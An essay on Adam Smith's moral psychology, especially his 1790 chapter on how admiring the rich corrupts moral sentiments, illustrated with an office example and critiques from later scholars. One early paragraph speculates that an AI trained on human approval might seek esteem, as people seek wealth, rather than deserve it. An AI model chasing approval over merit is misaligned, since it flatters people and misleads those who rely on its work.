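# Adam Smith on the admiration of the rich and great, and what it implies for approval-driven AI

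## Smith's moral psychology and the chapter he added in 1790

Adam Smith (1723–1790) was a Scottish philosopher now best known as the author of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). His first book, *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, came out in 1759, while he was Professor of Moral Philosophy at the University of Glasgow, and grew out of his lectures there. It is a theory of how people judge one another's conduct and their own. For the sixth edition, published in 1790 shortly before his death, Smith wrote a new chapter on people's admiration for the rich and the powerful. He called this admiration "the great and most universal cause of the corruption of our moral sentiments".

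Smith's theory bears on artificial intelligence because it concerns agents who want approval. Developers already train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers. A learning system's reward function scores what happens, or what the system thinks, and so shapes what the system comes to want. A programmer could in principle write one that makes human approval rewarding in itself. If people who want esteem tend to pursue wealth because it draws esteem more readily than virtue does, a machine that wants approval might do the same.

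### Sympathy and approval

An office example can illustrate the main ideas. Ben writes a report over several weekends. Anna presents it, and their manager, assuming she wrote it, congratulates her in front of everyone. Ben is angry. Clara, who works in another department and knows Ben wrote the report, is watching.

Clara's reaction to Ben is an example of what Smith calls sympathy. She can't feel Ben's anger directly, so she imagines herself in his place, with her weekends gone and somebody else enjoying the congratulations, and feels something like his anger, but more weakly. Smith's own examples are more physical. A crowd watching a dancer on a slack rope will writhe and balance as the dancer does, and people who see a blow about to land on someone's leg draw back their own. Smith doesn't limit the word to pity. If the manager had congratulated Ben, Clara could have shared his pleasure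 in the same way.

In Smith's account, sympathy comes less from seeing a feeling than from seeing the situation that causes it. A visitor who walks in and finds Ben glaring at Anna will probably side with Anna, because he can see that Ben is angry with her but doesn't know what provoked him. An observer may therefore feel something on another person's behalf that the person does not feel. Smith mentions that we blush for a man too brazen to be embarrassed, and pity someone who has lost his reason and is laughing and singing. The observer is responding to an imagined version of the other person's life, which may be wrong.

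For Smith, to approve of someone's feeling is to notice that one fully shares it. Clara compares the anger she feels on Ben's behalf with the anger he shows. If he speaks to the manager that afternoon, plainly and calmly, his anger matches hers and she thinks it proper. If he shouts at Anna across the room, he shows more anger than Clara can feel on his behalf, and she disapproves. She has no other way to judge. Smith writes, "I judge of your sight by my sight", and says the same of resentment and love. Clara need not even feel anything at that moment. A passer-by with other things on his mind may be unmoved by a stranger whose father has just died, and still approve of the stranger's grief, because he knows from experience that he would share it if he stopped to think.

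Smith's friend, the philosopher David Hume, raised a difficulty with this in a letter to him in July 1759. Approval is always agreeable, but sympathy with grief or anger is painful, so Hume asked how approval could rest on sympathy. Smith replied in a footnote to the second edition that the observer has two feelings. Clara's share of Ben's anger is unpleasant, but noticing that her anger agrees with his gives her a second feeling, which is always pleasant, and approval consists in this second feeling.

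The person observed enjoys the agreement too. According to Smith, nothing pleases us more than to find that others share our feelings, and Ben will be a good deal happier once Clara tells him that she saw what happened. Smith argues that this pleasure comes too quickly, and over matters too trivial, to arise from a calculation that we may need allies' help. A man whose joke falls flat is mortified at once, even though nothing but the joke is at stake. People therefore want agreement from others for its own sake, whatever favours it may also bring.

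Readers who came to Smith from his economics have often taken sympathy to mean kindness. D. D. Raphael and A. L. Macfie, who edited the Glasgow edition of *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, think this confusion led to the old belief that the book contradicts *The Wealth of Nations*, with sympathy driving people in one and selfishness in the other. They point out that Smith uses sympathy to explain moral judgment, and that he allows many different motives for action. One person can therefore sympathise completely with another and do nothing to help.

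### The impartial spectator

Ben also has to judge himself. He can do this by asking how his anger would look to an observer who knew all the facts and had no stake in the affair. Smith calls this imagined observer the impartial spectator. The observer would know things Clara does not, for instance that Anna tried to correct the manager afterwards, and would not share Ben's fondness for his own grievance. Earlier philosophers, among them Hume and Smith's teacher Francis Hutcheson, had explained moral judgment by the reactions of a spectator. Raphael and Macfie argue that Smith was original in using the idea to explain conscience. On his account, a person learns to judge by watching others and being watched by them, and then judges himself in the same way.

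If conscience reflects social attitudes, as that account holds, how can it ever be better than popular opinion? Sir Gilbert Elliot, a correspondent of Smith's, seems to have raised this objection within months of publication. His letter is lost, but Raphael and Macfie reconstruct its point from Smith's reply of October 1759. Smith's answer, which he worked into the second edition, was that real onlookers are often ignorant or see things out of proportion, and that the imagination can supply an observer without those defects. Ben may therefore have a clear conscience even when the whole office thinks he is a sulker.

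At that stage, Smith still held that conscience derives most of its authority from public opinion, even though it so often overrules that opinion. In 1790 he removed that statement and wrote that the tribunals of conscience and opinion rest on principles "in reality different and distinct". The editors see the change as a sign of his growing scepticism about popular opinion, which fits well with the new chapter, where he accuses most of mankind of admiring the wrong people.

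The phrase "impartial spectator", however, covers observers of very different quality. The AdamSmithWorks essay *A Brief History of the Editions of TMS* (2020) distinguishes several grades of them in the 1790 text. The lowest is any bystander with nothing to gain or lose, such as a neighbour who overhears a quarrel, and the highest is an observer with godlike knowledge and goodwill towards everyone. Smith never sets out such a scale himself, and the essay treats it as implicit. Having no stake is evidently not enough to make a judgment sound. The neighbour may have no interest in the quarrel and still hold all the prejudices of the town, and Smith himself remarks in the new chapter that the admirers of wealth are most often disinterested, expecting nothing from the people they admire.

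### Praise and praiseworthiness

The two tribunals correspond to two desires. Love of praise is the desire for other people's approval. Love of praiseworthiness is the desire to deserve approval, whether or not anyone gives it.

Anna's manager has praised her for a report she did not write. If she wants only praise, she will be pleased, but if she wants to deserve it, she will be embarrassed and will want to correct the mistake even if she loses the praise. Ben did the work, and only Clara knows. He could still be content if he cared only about deserving approval, but Smith thought such people were rare. As early as 1759, he reserved this contentment for the person "confirmed in wisdom and real philosophy", who is satisfied to deserve approval and doesn't much mind if nobody notices him.

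Most people have both desires. "We desire both to be respectable and to be respected", Smith writes in the 1790 chapter, where "respectable" means worthy of respect. In much of ordinary life people don't have to choose between the two, because the easiest way to earn praise for a good report is to write one. But satisfying one desire may not satisfy the other when praise depends on something other than the work, as in Ben's office, where it went to the person standing at the front of the room.

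### The revision of 1790

The new chapter is the third and last in section iii of Part I. It replaced "Of the stoical philosophy", a chapter in the first five editions on the ancient school that held all outward conditions of life to be equal for a wise man. The first edition's contents list puts that chapter directly after the one on ambition and the distinction of ranks, in what was then section iv; Smith renumbered the sections in 1761. Raphael and Macfie record that he moved some of the Stoic material to Part VII, where he was collecting his discussions of the Stoics, and cut some. The old chapter's closing pages, on why a brave man can bear the scaffold better than the pillory, stayed where they were and became the end of the chapter on ambition.

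Smith also criticized worldly esteem in the displaced chapter. He opened it by observing that people's excessive preference for some conditions of life over others is "in a great measure without any foundation", because a person can act well, and so deserve approval, in any of them. This point concerns what is worth envying, and a reader could accept it without thinking that anyone's moral judgment was faulty.

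The preceding chapter, on ambition and ranks, also dates from 1759, so Smith had long written about the admiration of the rich. Raphael and Macfie trace the theme further back, to Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature*. In the 1759 chapter Smith had already blamed the pursuit of social rank for "all the rapine and injustice" that avarice and ambition have brought into the world. In 1790 he put new emphasis on the damage to moral judgment. The editors describe him as "less complacent" by then, but he still thought respect for rank both natural and useful to social order, and he repeated the point in another part of the same edition.

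Smith did not mention the chapter in his letters to Thomas Cadell, his London publisher, about what he was adding to the book. On 15 March 1788, during what AdamSmithWorks describes as a four-month leave from the Edinburgh Custom House, he told Cadell that he was making additions to every part. The most important would go into the parts on the sense of duty and the history of moral philosophy. The manuscript of this letter is in Glasgow, and *Scottish Thought and Letters in the Eighteenth Century*, a guide to the University of Glasgow's collections, gives the same two subjects. Smith called himself "a very slow workman" and hoped to finish in June. On 31 March 1789 he was still working on the additions, and announced a completely new sixth part containing "a practical system of Morality". The additions went to the press around the end of that year. The chapter on corruption may have been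 a late idea, but it may equally have been one of the many additions that he did not list.

Smith's *Advertisement to the Sixth Edition* (1790), a short preface, lists the chapter first among the "principal alterations", though the list follows the order of the book. That he counted one short chapter as a principal alteration, alongside a wholly new Part VI, is better evidence of its importance to him. The Victorian biographer John Rae, in *Revision of the "Theory"*, a chapter of his *Life of Adam Smith* (1895), went further and called it the most important of the new contributions. Rae is less reliable on the book's history. Raphael and Macfie document substantial changes in the second edition, including the reply to Elliot, but Rae wrote that the book had never been revised before 1790, a belief that Smith's own preface encourages.

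Rae also reports that Cadell wanted to sell the additions separately, for people who owned an earlier edition, but Smith refused. Dugald Stewart, a younger philosopher who carried the message to London in May 1789, gave the reason as "the nature of the work". Smith evidently meant the additions to be read in their places, and the corruption chapter does depend on the preceding chapter, on ambition, because its title refers to "this disposition" to admire the rich, which Smith has just described there.

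Smith left no explanation of why the subject had come to trouble him. AdamSmithWorks suggests he was influenced by his years of work on wealth and politics for *The Wealth of Nations* and by the growth of consumption around him, as rising wages in England let people buy coffee, tobacco and good linen that their parents had gone without. Both influences are plausible, but the Advertisement and the letters to Cadell confirm neither.

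The chapter concerns what Smith calls "wealth and greatness", meaning riches, high rank and power considered apart from their owner's real worth. Smith argues that people respect wealth and greatness with a feeling so close to the respect they owe to wisdom and virtue that careless observers confuse the two. This disposition helps to keep society in order, but it also corrupts moral judgment, because people give the rich the honour that the virtuous deserve and the poor the contempt that the vicious deserve. Since everyone wants to be respected, and soon finds that the world pays more attention to wealth than to virtue, many people set out to become rich or powerful, and too often abandon virtue when it conflicts with that aim.

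## Why people sympathise with the rich and overlook the poor

Smith had already explained this attention to wealth in 1759, in the two chapters before the one on corruption. He first describes a general difference between sharing other people's joy and sharing their sorrow, then applies it to the rich and the poor.

### Joy and sorrow

Most people would probably guess that we sympathise more with sorrow than with joy, and Smith concedes much of the case for this. Pain is sharper than pleasure, so sharing someone's pain is also sharper than sharing their pleasure. We feel some sympathy even for a mourner who grieves too much, but only contempt for a man who skips about with excessive joy. We also notice our sympathy with sorrow more because we struggle against it.

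Smith's own claim is that, when envy doesn't interfere, an observer usually comes closer to sharing another person's joy than their sorrow. Suppose that Ben, from the office example, wins a promotion, and that his wife dies a year later. The death may shake Clara more than the promotion pleased her, but her sorrow will fall far short of Ben's, whereas she may have been nearly as happy as he was about the promotion. This difference affects moral judgment because, in Smith's theory, to approve of a feeling is to share it fully. Clara can pity Ben sincerely and still be unable to share all of his grief.

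Smith believed that a person with good health, no debts and a clear conscience is already about as happy as anyone can be, and that most people are in this condition. Good fortune can raise someone only a little above it, but misfortune can push them very far below it. An observer in ordinary spirits therefore has to change his own mood much less to share someone's joy than to share their sorrow, which is part of the reason people sympathise more readily with the rich than with the poor.

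Sharing joy is also pleasant, while sharing grief hurts. Guests at a christening are cheerful without trying, but people at a funeral usually manage only "an affected gravity". A friend who comes to offer condolences may reproach himself for feeling so little, and work himself up into an "artificial sympathy" that vanishes when he leaves the room.

People in trouble know that others are reluctant to share their sorrow, so they hide half of what they feel. Those who don't hide it risk contempt. Smith's example is the Duke of Biron, a French marshal executed in 1602. He had often braved death in battle, but disgraced himself by weeping on the scaffold. Smith says that we despise such people "unjustly, perhaps", but he wonders whether we can call a feeling unjust when nature forces it on us.

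All this rests on Smith's observation of the people around him, and he assumes an observer who is fairly comfortable. The feelings of someone who is ill or in debt must shift further to share a neighbour's joy, and less far to share a neighbour's sorrow. If fewer people are healthy and free of debt than Smith supposed, the argument from distance applies to fewer observers. The argument from pleasure doesn't depend on the observer's circumstances in the same way.

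### What people want from riches

Smith opens the next chapter by arguing that we display our riches and conceal our poverty because others share our joy more readily than our sorrow. He then asks why people pursue riches. He rules out the necessities of life, because the wages of the lowest labourer buy food, clothing and a house, support a family, and leave something over for luxuries. He also rules out comfort, since, he says, everybody knows that people sleep no better in a palace than in a cottage. Yet people brought up in the higher ranks would think it worse than death to live as the labourer does, even if they never had to work.

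Smith says the advantages we seek from wealth and rank are "to be observed, to be attended to, to be taken notice of" with sympathy and approval. He calls this motive vanity, which depends on believing that others notice and approve of us. The rich man is fonder of his wealth for this attention than for anything else it brings him. High rank takes away some of his leisure and liberty, but most people think the attention is worth the loss.

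Smith rules out motives other than vanity too quickly. People might want money to protect themselves against illness or old age, or to avoid having to obey an employer, and neither motive is vanity. Gilbert (1997), in *Adam Smith on the Nature and Causes of Poverty*, points out that Smith never considers, in this book or later, how labourers are to live if injury, sickness or age stops their wages. A labourer who saved against that risk would want money for a reason Smith leaves out.

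Smith is more convincing about people who already have plenty. He says that statesmen who have lost office mostly fail when they try to despise the honours they can no longer reach. They are idle and bored, and cheer up only when they talk of their former greatness or plot to recover it. He also describes the captive king of Macedon, whom the Roman general Aemilius Paulus led through Rome in his triumph. The king walked like a man stunned, although by most accounts he was to spend the rest of his life in ease and security. Smith concludes that the loss of his admirers had crushed him. But the king had also lost his kingdom and his power to command, so we can't tell how much of his distress came from losing attention. The statesmen are better evidence, because many of them had chosen to give up ambition for an easier life and still could not enjoy it.

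### How observers imagine the life of the rich

People sympathise with the rich because they see the house and the carriage and imagine the happiness that goes with them. Smith says that the imagination paints the condition of the great in "delusive colours", until it looks like the perfect life people have daydreamed about. They therefore side with those who seem to be living it, want them to have whatever they wish for, and think it a pity that anything, even death, should spoil such happiness. Sympathy responds mainly to a person's situation, so observers can sympathise with a rich man without finding out whether he is happy.

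The argument from distance explains why Clara can enjoy Ben's promotion, but it doesn't explain awe at a palace. If observers imagine that a king lives in bliss, his state is no longer a short distance from their own. Their sympathy must then come mostly from the pleasure of sharing joy. They enter into the king's imagined bliss because it is delightful to imagine and because the daydream was theirs to begin with.

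*Adam Smith on What Is Wrong with Economic Inequality* (Rasmussen, 2016) attributes to Smith the view that extreme inequality leads people to sympathise more readily with the rich than with the poor. In these two chapters, Smith treats this tendency as general and doesn't say that inequality must be extreme to produce it, though the daydream does require some people to be rich enough to appear in it.

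### Admiration without hope of favour

Smith thinks most admirers of wealth are "disinterested", in the sense that they don't defer to the rich in the hope of getting something from them. He accepts that some people flatter the rich for this simpler reason, but denies that it is the usual cause of deference, because the great can benefit only a few people while almost everybody takes an interest in their fortunes.

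Smith also denies that people defer to their superiors because they see that social order depends on it, since they keep deferring even when good order requires them to resist. Philosophers may teach that kings are the people's servants and can be deposed when the public interest requires it, but Smith says we are naturally inclined to submit to kings for their own sake. Only the most violent fear or hatred will make people oppose their king, and even then they soon relent. Smith attributes the restoration of the monarchy after the English civil wars to compassion for the executed Charles I.

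Some twenty years earlier, Hume had argued at greater length against explaining this esteem by the hope of favour. In *Of our esteem for the rich and powerful*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, he considers three possible causes: the beautiful things the rich own, the hope of a share in them, and sympathy with the owner's enjoyment. He settles on sympathy. Captors treat prisoners of war with the respect due to their rank, though the prisoners cannot reward them. People honour a man for his rich ancestors, though the ancestors are dead and can do nothing for them. And a man with enough money of his own who joins a group of strangers shows each of them more or less deference as he learns how rich they are, though he expects nothing from them and might refuse anything they offered.

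Hume then considers the objection that we may have learned to expect help from rich people and so, out of habit, respect even those who will never help us. He replies that such a habit could only come from fairly uniform experience, and that of a hundred wealthy men he meets, there may not be one he can expect any advantage from.

This reply is weaker than his examples. One great favour from a patron, or one act of revenge, might teach a whole village to be respectful, and children can learn deference from their parents without testing whether it benefits them. Hume and Smith have good reason to say that most admirers are not calculating their own advantage, but self-interest may have played a part in how the admirers first acquired the disposition.

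Smith also described a society in which people defer to the rich in large part because they benefit from it. In his lectures on jurisprudence, which he gave at Glasgow in the 1760s and which Gilbert quotes, he says that in a nation of herdsmen, people without flocks can live only on what the rich give them, and the rich require service and dependence in return. The claim that most admiration is disinterested fits best where ordinary people earn their living without relying on any one rich man.

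Smith says that even the disinterested admirer enjoys the honour of obliging the great and regards their smile as full reward for any service. Such an admirer may therefore want their approval a good deal.

### The poor: overlooked, despised and ashamed

Smith says that the poor man is sometimes ignored and sometimes met with disgust, and that these are "entirely different". Usually nobody notices him, and he is as obscure in a crowd as in his own hovel. Prosperous people look away because his worries don't amuse them. If his distress is so extreme that they have to look, they feel disgust and are amazed that he dares to show himself and disturb their happiness. In either case he goes without the sympathetic attention that Smith thinks everyone wants.

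The poor man is also ashamed, though he has done nothing wrong, because he sees himself as others see him and knows that they feel hardly any of his distress. Such contempt can hurt more than a serious injury. Smith says a gentleman would rather appear at a party covered in blood and wounds than in filth and rags, because the guests would pity the wounds and laugh at the rags. So the poor man hides his poverty if he can, and even people who might have sympathised with him don't know about it.

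Gilbert observes that poverty in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* is almost entirely a matter of being isolated and feeling inferior, and that Smith's poor labourer has food, clothes and a home. Hunger and disease scarcely come into it, so the account leaves out much of eighteenth-century poverty. The omission helps the argument, because if the labourer is fed and housed, his shame must come from how others regard him.

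Smith's account is somewhat circular. People avoid the poor man because his distress is disagreeable, but much of his distress comes from their avoiding him. The ordinary cares of a poor household presumably cause the initial distress, and neglect then adds to it. Hume describes a similar circle for the rich, in which minds are "mirrors to one another". The rich man's pleasure pleases the onlooker, who esteems him for it. This esteem gives the rich man a second pleasure, which Hume thinks is the main reason people want riches.

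Observers may also believe bad things about the poor. AdamSmithWorks' *Adam Smith's Critique of the Public's Scrutiny of the Poor* (2022) cites Smith's complaint in Part V about "superficial minds" who take frugal, hard-working people for cowards, liars and thieves. People's greater readiness to share joy than sorrow cannot produce this belief by itself. An observer who fails to share a man's distress may think he complains too much, but has no reason to think he steals. Smith's explanation also needs people to come to associate low rank with vice.

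The political theorist Kristen Collins (2020) argues in *Observed without Sympathy* that knowing the contempt is undeserved often does not protect a poor person. Collins compares Smith's remarks on the poor with his discussion of an innocent man accused of a crime. The man's conscience acquits him, but when everyone around him condemns him, Smith writes, the impartial spectator within him gives its opinion "with fear and hesitation". Smith thinks the man's judgment of himself stays more or less the same, but becomes unsteady and no longer gives him any peace. In *Inequality and Surveillance During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a Mercatus Center essay from the same year, Collins quotes Smith's remark that the accusation seems to throw "a shadow of disgrace" over the man's character even in his own imagination. The only effective comfort Smith can suggest is trust in the judgment of God.

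Smith thinks a wise person can often do without praise but can't be even tolerably content under blame, so being indifferent to applause does little to protect someone from being hurt by contempt.

Collins's own comparison between the accused man and the poor fits some of the poor better than others. Collins applies it to American welfare programmes that question applicants about their sexual lives and their experience of violence, and whose participants often feel that officials are blaming them. Like the innocent man, these people face something close to an accusation, while the man in the crowd whom nobody looks at does not. Smith says that the violence and loudness of blame stun the conscience. Neglect is silent, so it may destroy a person's hopes without making him doubt his own character.

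### Envy, fallen kings and the miserable rich

Three kinds of case put some strain on the account. One is envy, which Smith allows for from the beginning by saying that people share joy readily only when they feel no envy. His claim would be empty if he could blame every failure of admiration on envy, but he specifies whom people envy. A man whom sudden good luck lifts far above his old station can't rely on sincere congratulations even from his best friends, however much he deserves his success. They resent that he is now their superior, and his new neighbours resent having him as an equal. A man who rises slowly, and whose promotion everyone has long expected, arouses little envy. Smith says that the crowd at a royal procession "never bear any envy to their superiors".

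We should therefore expect people to envy those who are close to them or newly rich, and to admire those whose rank is remote and long established. Later experiments are relevant to this pattern, but Smith's account of sympathy doesn't explain it. He treats envy as a separate passion, which arises when people compare someone else's fortune with their own.

"Never" is also too strong, by Smith's own evidence. Gilbert notes that in the jurisprudence lectures the poor of a herding society envy the rich so deeply that government becomes necessary, in stark contrast with their sympathy for the rich in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*. Perhaps a herdsman envies a neighbour whose cattle he sees every day, while a London crowd feels no rivalry with a king. That would fit what Smith says about the upstart, but it would also mean that admiration for the rich depends on social distance far more than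 his general statements suggest.

Smith says that observers feel ten times more compassion for a fallen king than for anyone else in the same trouble. When fishermen seized James II in December 1688, as he was trying to escape to France, pity for him almost prevented the Revolution. This compassion is harder to explain than sympathy with a reigning king, because a king who has lost his throne has only sorrow to share, like the poor, from whom observers turn away. Smith explains it by saying that observers measure a king's loss from the perfect happiness they had imagined for him.

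The same idea explains why people respond differently to two kinds of poverty. Smith says that someone who falls into poverty through an extraordinary misfortune can usually count on the sincere sympathy of his friends, even if he was partly to blame. Yet in a passage that Gilbert quotes, Smith writes that mere poverty "excites little compassion". Observers see no disaster to pity when a man has always been poor, because he has not visibly lost anything.

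The king of Macedon doesn't fit so well. His friends wept for him, and the Roman crowd grieved for his children, who were too young to understand what had happened. But the Romans despised the king for being willing to go on living after such a fall. Smith can answer with his earlier point that we look down on people who sink under their own misfortunes. Pity for a fallen king must then depend on how he bears the fall and how much fortitude the onlookers demand. Smith can explain afterwards why people pitied James and despised the Macedonian king, but he gives no rule for predicting which response a fallen king will get.

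Smith doesn't discuss, in these chapters, a rich man whom everyone knows to be miserable, but his account implies that the knowledge would do little to reduce people's admiration. Observers respond to the life they imagine, and Smith says that they attribute a superior happiness to kings "in spite of all that reason and experience can tell us". They know that people sleep no better in palaces, and they admire the owners anyway. On Hume's account, respect for a rich man should fade if he took no pleasure in his money, because observers would have no pleasure to share. Hume says that people respect a miser for money he will hardly ever spend because they share his pleasure in the power it gives him.

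On Smith's account, a particular grief, such as the death of a child, should bring the rich man extra pity because it spoils a life that had seemed perfect. The account is therefore consistent with both continued admiration and unusual compassion, but it would count against it if observers who learned of the man's misery simply began to treat him like anybody else. Smith admits that the illusion of a perfect life can fail. In Part IV, as Gilbert recounts, he calls power and riches "enormous and operose machines" that produce a few trifling conveniences, and he tells of a poor man's son who pursues them all his life and regrets it in old age. But Smith thinks it is good that nature deceives us in this way, because the deception keeps people working.

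## How admiration for wealth is mistaken for respect for virtue

Smith opens his 1790 chapter, *Of the Corruption of Our Moral Sentiments*, by arguing that most people confuse admiring a duke's life with respecting his character, and so give him a respect he could earn only by wisdom and virtue. A person could have every illusion about palaces that Smith describes and still judge people fairly. She might enjoy imagining the duke's life, as she would enjoy a novel, without thinking him a better man than his gardener.

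### The argument in six steps

Smith does not number his premises, but the first half of the chapter contains six steps:

1. People want to be respected, and they also want to deserve respect.
2. The world respects wealth and greatness as well as wisdom and virtue, and often pays more attention to the rich than to the wise.
3. Two roads therefore lead to esteem. One is to study wisdom and practise virtue, and the other is to acquire wealth and greatness.
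4. Respect for wealth and respect for virtue are different feelings, but they feel very much alike.
5. Inattentive observers therefore mistake one for the other.
6. As a result, people often give wealth the respect that is due only to wisdom and virtue, and give poverty the contempt that is due only to vice and folly.

The conclusion depends on Smith's claim that respect is due *only* to wisdom and virtue. If wealth deserved some respect too, people who confused admiration for wealth with respect for virtue would misunderstand their own feelings, but they might still treat the rich roughly as they should. Smith doesn't defend the claim. He presents it as an old complaint of moralists and seems to expect the reader to accept it.

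Smith describes the two roads to respect, wealth and virtue, as two portraits on which a person may model himself. The portrait of wealth is "gaudy and glittering" and catches every eye. The portrait of virtue has the more beautiful outline, but hardly anyone except a careful observer notices it. Smith says that the roads lead "equally" to respect, but by his own account people want to deserve respect as well as to acquire and enjoy it, and money cannot make anyone deserve it. Essential Scholars (2022) explains that, for Smith, groundless praise gives "no solid joy" because we know that a properly informed impartial spectator would not join in it. Someone who saw his own position clearly would therefore find that wealth brought him only part of what he wanted. Smith thinks the two roads mostly coincide in ordinary occupations, so few people have to choose.

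### Why the two feelings resemble each other

Smith compares the two kinds of respect to two faces that differ in some features but have the same general air. He adds that it takes no great discernment to tell them apart, and that people confuse them because they aren't paying attention.

Smith does not explain the resemblance in this chapter, but his 1759 definition of admiration suggests a reason. He defined it as complete sympathy and approval mixed with wonder and surprise. His example is Cato, the Roman statesman who killed himself when his enemies had surrounded him. Onlookers never feel much of another person's suffering, but Cato shows so little that they can share everything he shows, and the effort this must take astonishes them. The same onlookers, watching a king at a feast, would readily share the happiness they imagine he feels, and the splendour would astonish them.

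*Adam Smith and the Wealth-Worshipping Spectator* (Elazar, 2023) makes a similar connection. In Smith's theory, great or beautiful things arouse admiration, and the imagination presents the pleasures of wealth as grand, beautiful and noble. The onlooker therefore feels full agreement mixed with wonder at both Cato's self-command and the king's feast, even though the self-command is Cato's own achievement and the feast is merely part of the king's situation. An onlooker who attended only to how he felt could easily miss this difference.

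Smith's remark about discernment bears on a question that Liu (2023), in *Smith at 300*, finds in the chapter: how do we know whether we respect someone for wealth or for wisdom and virtue? Liu takes this to be less about the morals of commercial society than about a general problem of knowledge. One method is to imagine the person without the money. To find out why she looks up to the firm's owner, Clara, from the office example, can ask herself what she would think of him if he lost the firm. The question isn't hard, but she has no particular reason to ask it, because her feeling already seems to her like ordinary respect.

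### Three meanings of corruption

The word "corruption" could mean an observer's wrong judgment, a society's wrong standard, or a worse character in the person who seeks esteem. Smith switches between these meanings without saying so, and different steps of his argument support different ones.

Suppose the owner arrives in a chauffeur-driven car and makes a commonplace remark about Ben's report. Clara is impressed. If she recognised her feeling as pleasure in his way of life, she would make no mistake about him, but she takes it for respect and treats the remark as shrewd. Her judgment is wrong because the owner has shown no wisdom. She makes the mistake because the two feelings are similar and she is inattentive. The desire for esteem plays no part in it, since she would misjudge the owner even if he cared nothing for her opinion.

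Many people could make Clara's mistake while everyone still agreed, when asked, that wisdom and virtue are what count. They would have a sound standard and apply it badly. Elazar thinks the damage goes further, and that people absorb their society's admiration for wealth into their conscience and judge themselves by an imagined "wealth-worshipping spectator" instead of the impartial one. Elazar compares this with Smith's remarks, also from the 1790 edition, on hostile nations and factions. A partisan may lose the notion of impartiality altogether and suppose that God shares his prejudices, whereas a man who deceives himself for selfish reasons has a real notion of what is right and turns away from it.

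The six steps do not establish that a society's standard has changed in this way. For that, Smith also needs his account of how people learn to judge themselves from the judgments of those around them. Some of his evidence counts against such a change. The vain men he mentions, who pretend to fashionable vices that they disapprove of "in their hearts", evidently still know the right standard, as do the moralists who have complained in every age. Elazar's reading probably describes only some of the people Smith has in mind.

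The third possibility, that a person who seeks esteem becomes worse, arises because wealth and virtue both bring respect. Anyone who wants respect therefore has a motive to pursue wealth, and to neglect virtue where the two conflict. He need not be confused himself, since even a cynic who knew that the rich deserve no special respect could want money for the respect it would bring. The confusion of feelings matters here mainly because it helps explain why other people give that respect so freely.

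If Elazar is right, however, the ambitious man Smith describes usually does want to deserve admiration, but is mistaken about what deserves it. Elazar points out that Smith describes such people in the 1759 edition as seeking approval, and repeatedly adds in the 1790 edition that they want to be worthy of it. In that case, the confusion misleads the ambitious man as well as his admirers.

### Smith's test cases

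Smith supports his claim about misdirected respect with comparisons. In the simplest one, two people have equal merit but unequal fortunes, and Smith says there is "scarce any man" who does not respect the rich one more. The extra respect must therefore come from fortune. But the comparison does not show that anyone confuses admiration for wealth with respect for virtue, because an observer might knowingly respect both people for their virtue and respect the rich one more for his fortune.

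Smith next says that most people admire the presumption and vanity of the great much more than the "real and solid merit" of the humble. This would be hard to explain as an extra allowance for rank, since the observers are admiring faults. He limits this claim to "most men", whereas he says that nearly everyone prefers the rich man when merits are equal. Smith believed that a small party of the wise and virtuous admire virtue steadily. They would presumably prefer a humble man of greater merit, though Smith's wording implies that even most of them lean towards the rich man when merits are equal.

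Smith also observes that people commonly resent a poor man's single breach of the rules of temperance and propriety more than they resent a man of fashion for flouting them constantly and openly. A fair observer should blame the rich man more, because he has broken the same rules far more often and without shame. A poor man's drinking can take food from his children, while a lord can drink every night and still feed his own. That difference could justify more alarm about the poor man's conduct, but it does not explain why people look on the lord's profligacy with much less contempt. Smith allows that vice can completely degrade a man of high rank, but only when it is very great.

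His fullest example comes from the 1759 chapter on ambition. For most of his reign, people across Europe regarded Louis XIV of France as the perfect model of a great prince. Smith asks how Louis acquired this reputation, and rules out justice, courage, hard work, knowledge and judgment. He points instead to Louis's position as the most powerful king in Europe, and quotes a historian who says that Louis surpassed his courtiers in his figure, handsome features and noble voice. His walk suited his rank and "would have been ridiculous in any other person". When an old officer faltered while asking for a favour, and said he hoped the king would believe that he did not tremble like this before the enemy, Louis granted the request.

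The remark about the king's walk is another comparison, in which the behaviour stays the same and the rank changes. Smith completes it a page later with the coxcomb, a man of lower rank who copies the manners of the great and earns a double share of contempt. Unlike the 1790 comparisons, the example of Louis also shows that admiration for rank, besides adding to the king's credit, made people think less of virtues they would have respected elsewhere. Smith says that in the king's presence no other virtue seemed to have any merit, and that knowledge, industry, valour and beneficence "trembled" and lost all dignity.

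Louis's case has some weaknesses as evidence. His good looks and fine voice were personal gifts, so the admiration did not come from rank alone. Smith also asserts without argument that the king's talents were not much above mediocrity, and a reader who rated them higher would think his reputation less mistaken. Smith's best reply is that Louis kept a good deal of respect after his death, among people who had never seen or heard him.

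### Can a nearly universal feeling be corrupt?

Smith writes that to say mere wealth deserves respect is hardly consistent with good morals, or even with "good language". Yet he concedes, against his own argument, that wealth almost always gets respect, and so we may consider it "in some respects" a natural object of respect.

Smith does not contradict himself if "natural" means only that people regularly respond to wealth in this way, as children do to sugar. But he is a sentimentalist, meaning that he explains right and wrong by what people feel, and it is not obvious how such a theory could fault a response that nearly everyone has. He faced a smaller version of this problem in 1759, when he hesitated to say that we are unjust to feel contempt for a man who weeps at his own misfortunes. In 1790 he said without hesitation that people bestow contempt on the poor "most unjustly". The change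 is defensible if contempt for the poor comes from inattention, which people can resist, as the small party of the wise does.

Some scholars would remove the difficulty by reading the book as descriptive psychology, which reports how people judge without endorsing their judgments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adam Smith’s Moral and Political Philosophy* finds this hard to reconcile with Smith's many moral judgments in the book. The entry suggests that he described how our moral faculties work partly so that readers could see how they go wrong. If so, he needs a standard for judging that they have gone wrong.

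Sagar (2025) concludes in *Adam Smith, David Hume, and the Problem of Moral Relativism* that Smith does not answer the relativist. Smith held that a person who grew up alone could no more judge his own character than the beauty of his own face. Elliot's objection about conscience and popular opinion therefore also applies to whole societies, which may approve of something wrong. Smith takes up the influence of custom in Part V of *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, where his hardest case is the ancient Athenians' practice of leaving unwanted infants to die. He calls the practice horrible and blames long custom for it, but he maintains that custom can warp the moral sentiments without entirely perverting them. Custom may excuse a particular practice, but it could never corrupt people's general conduct to the same degree, because no society that behaved so badly in everything could survive. Sagar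 replies that the practice depended on wider Athenian beliefs about family and civic duty, so Smith cannot separate it from the Athenians' general conduct.

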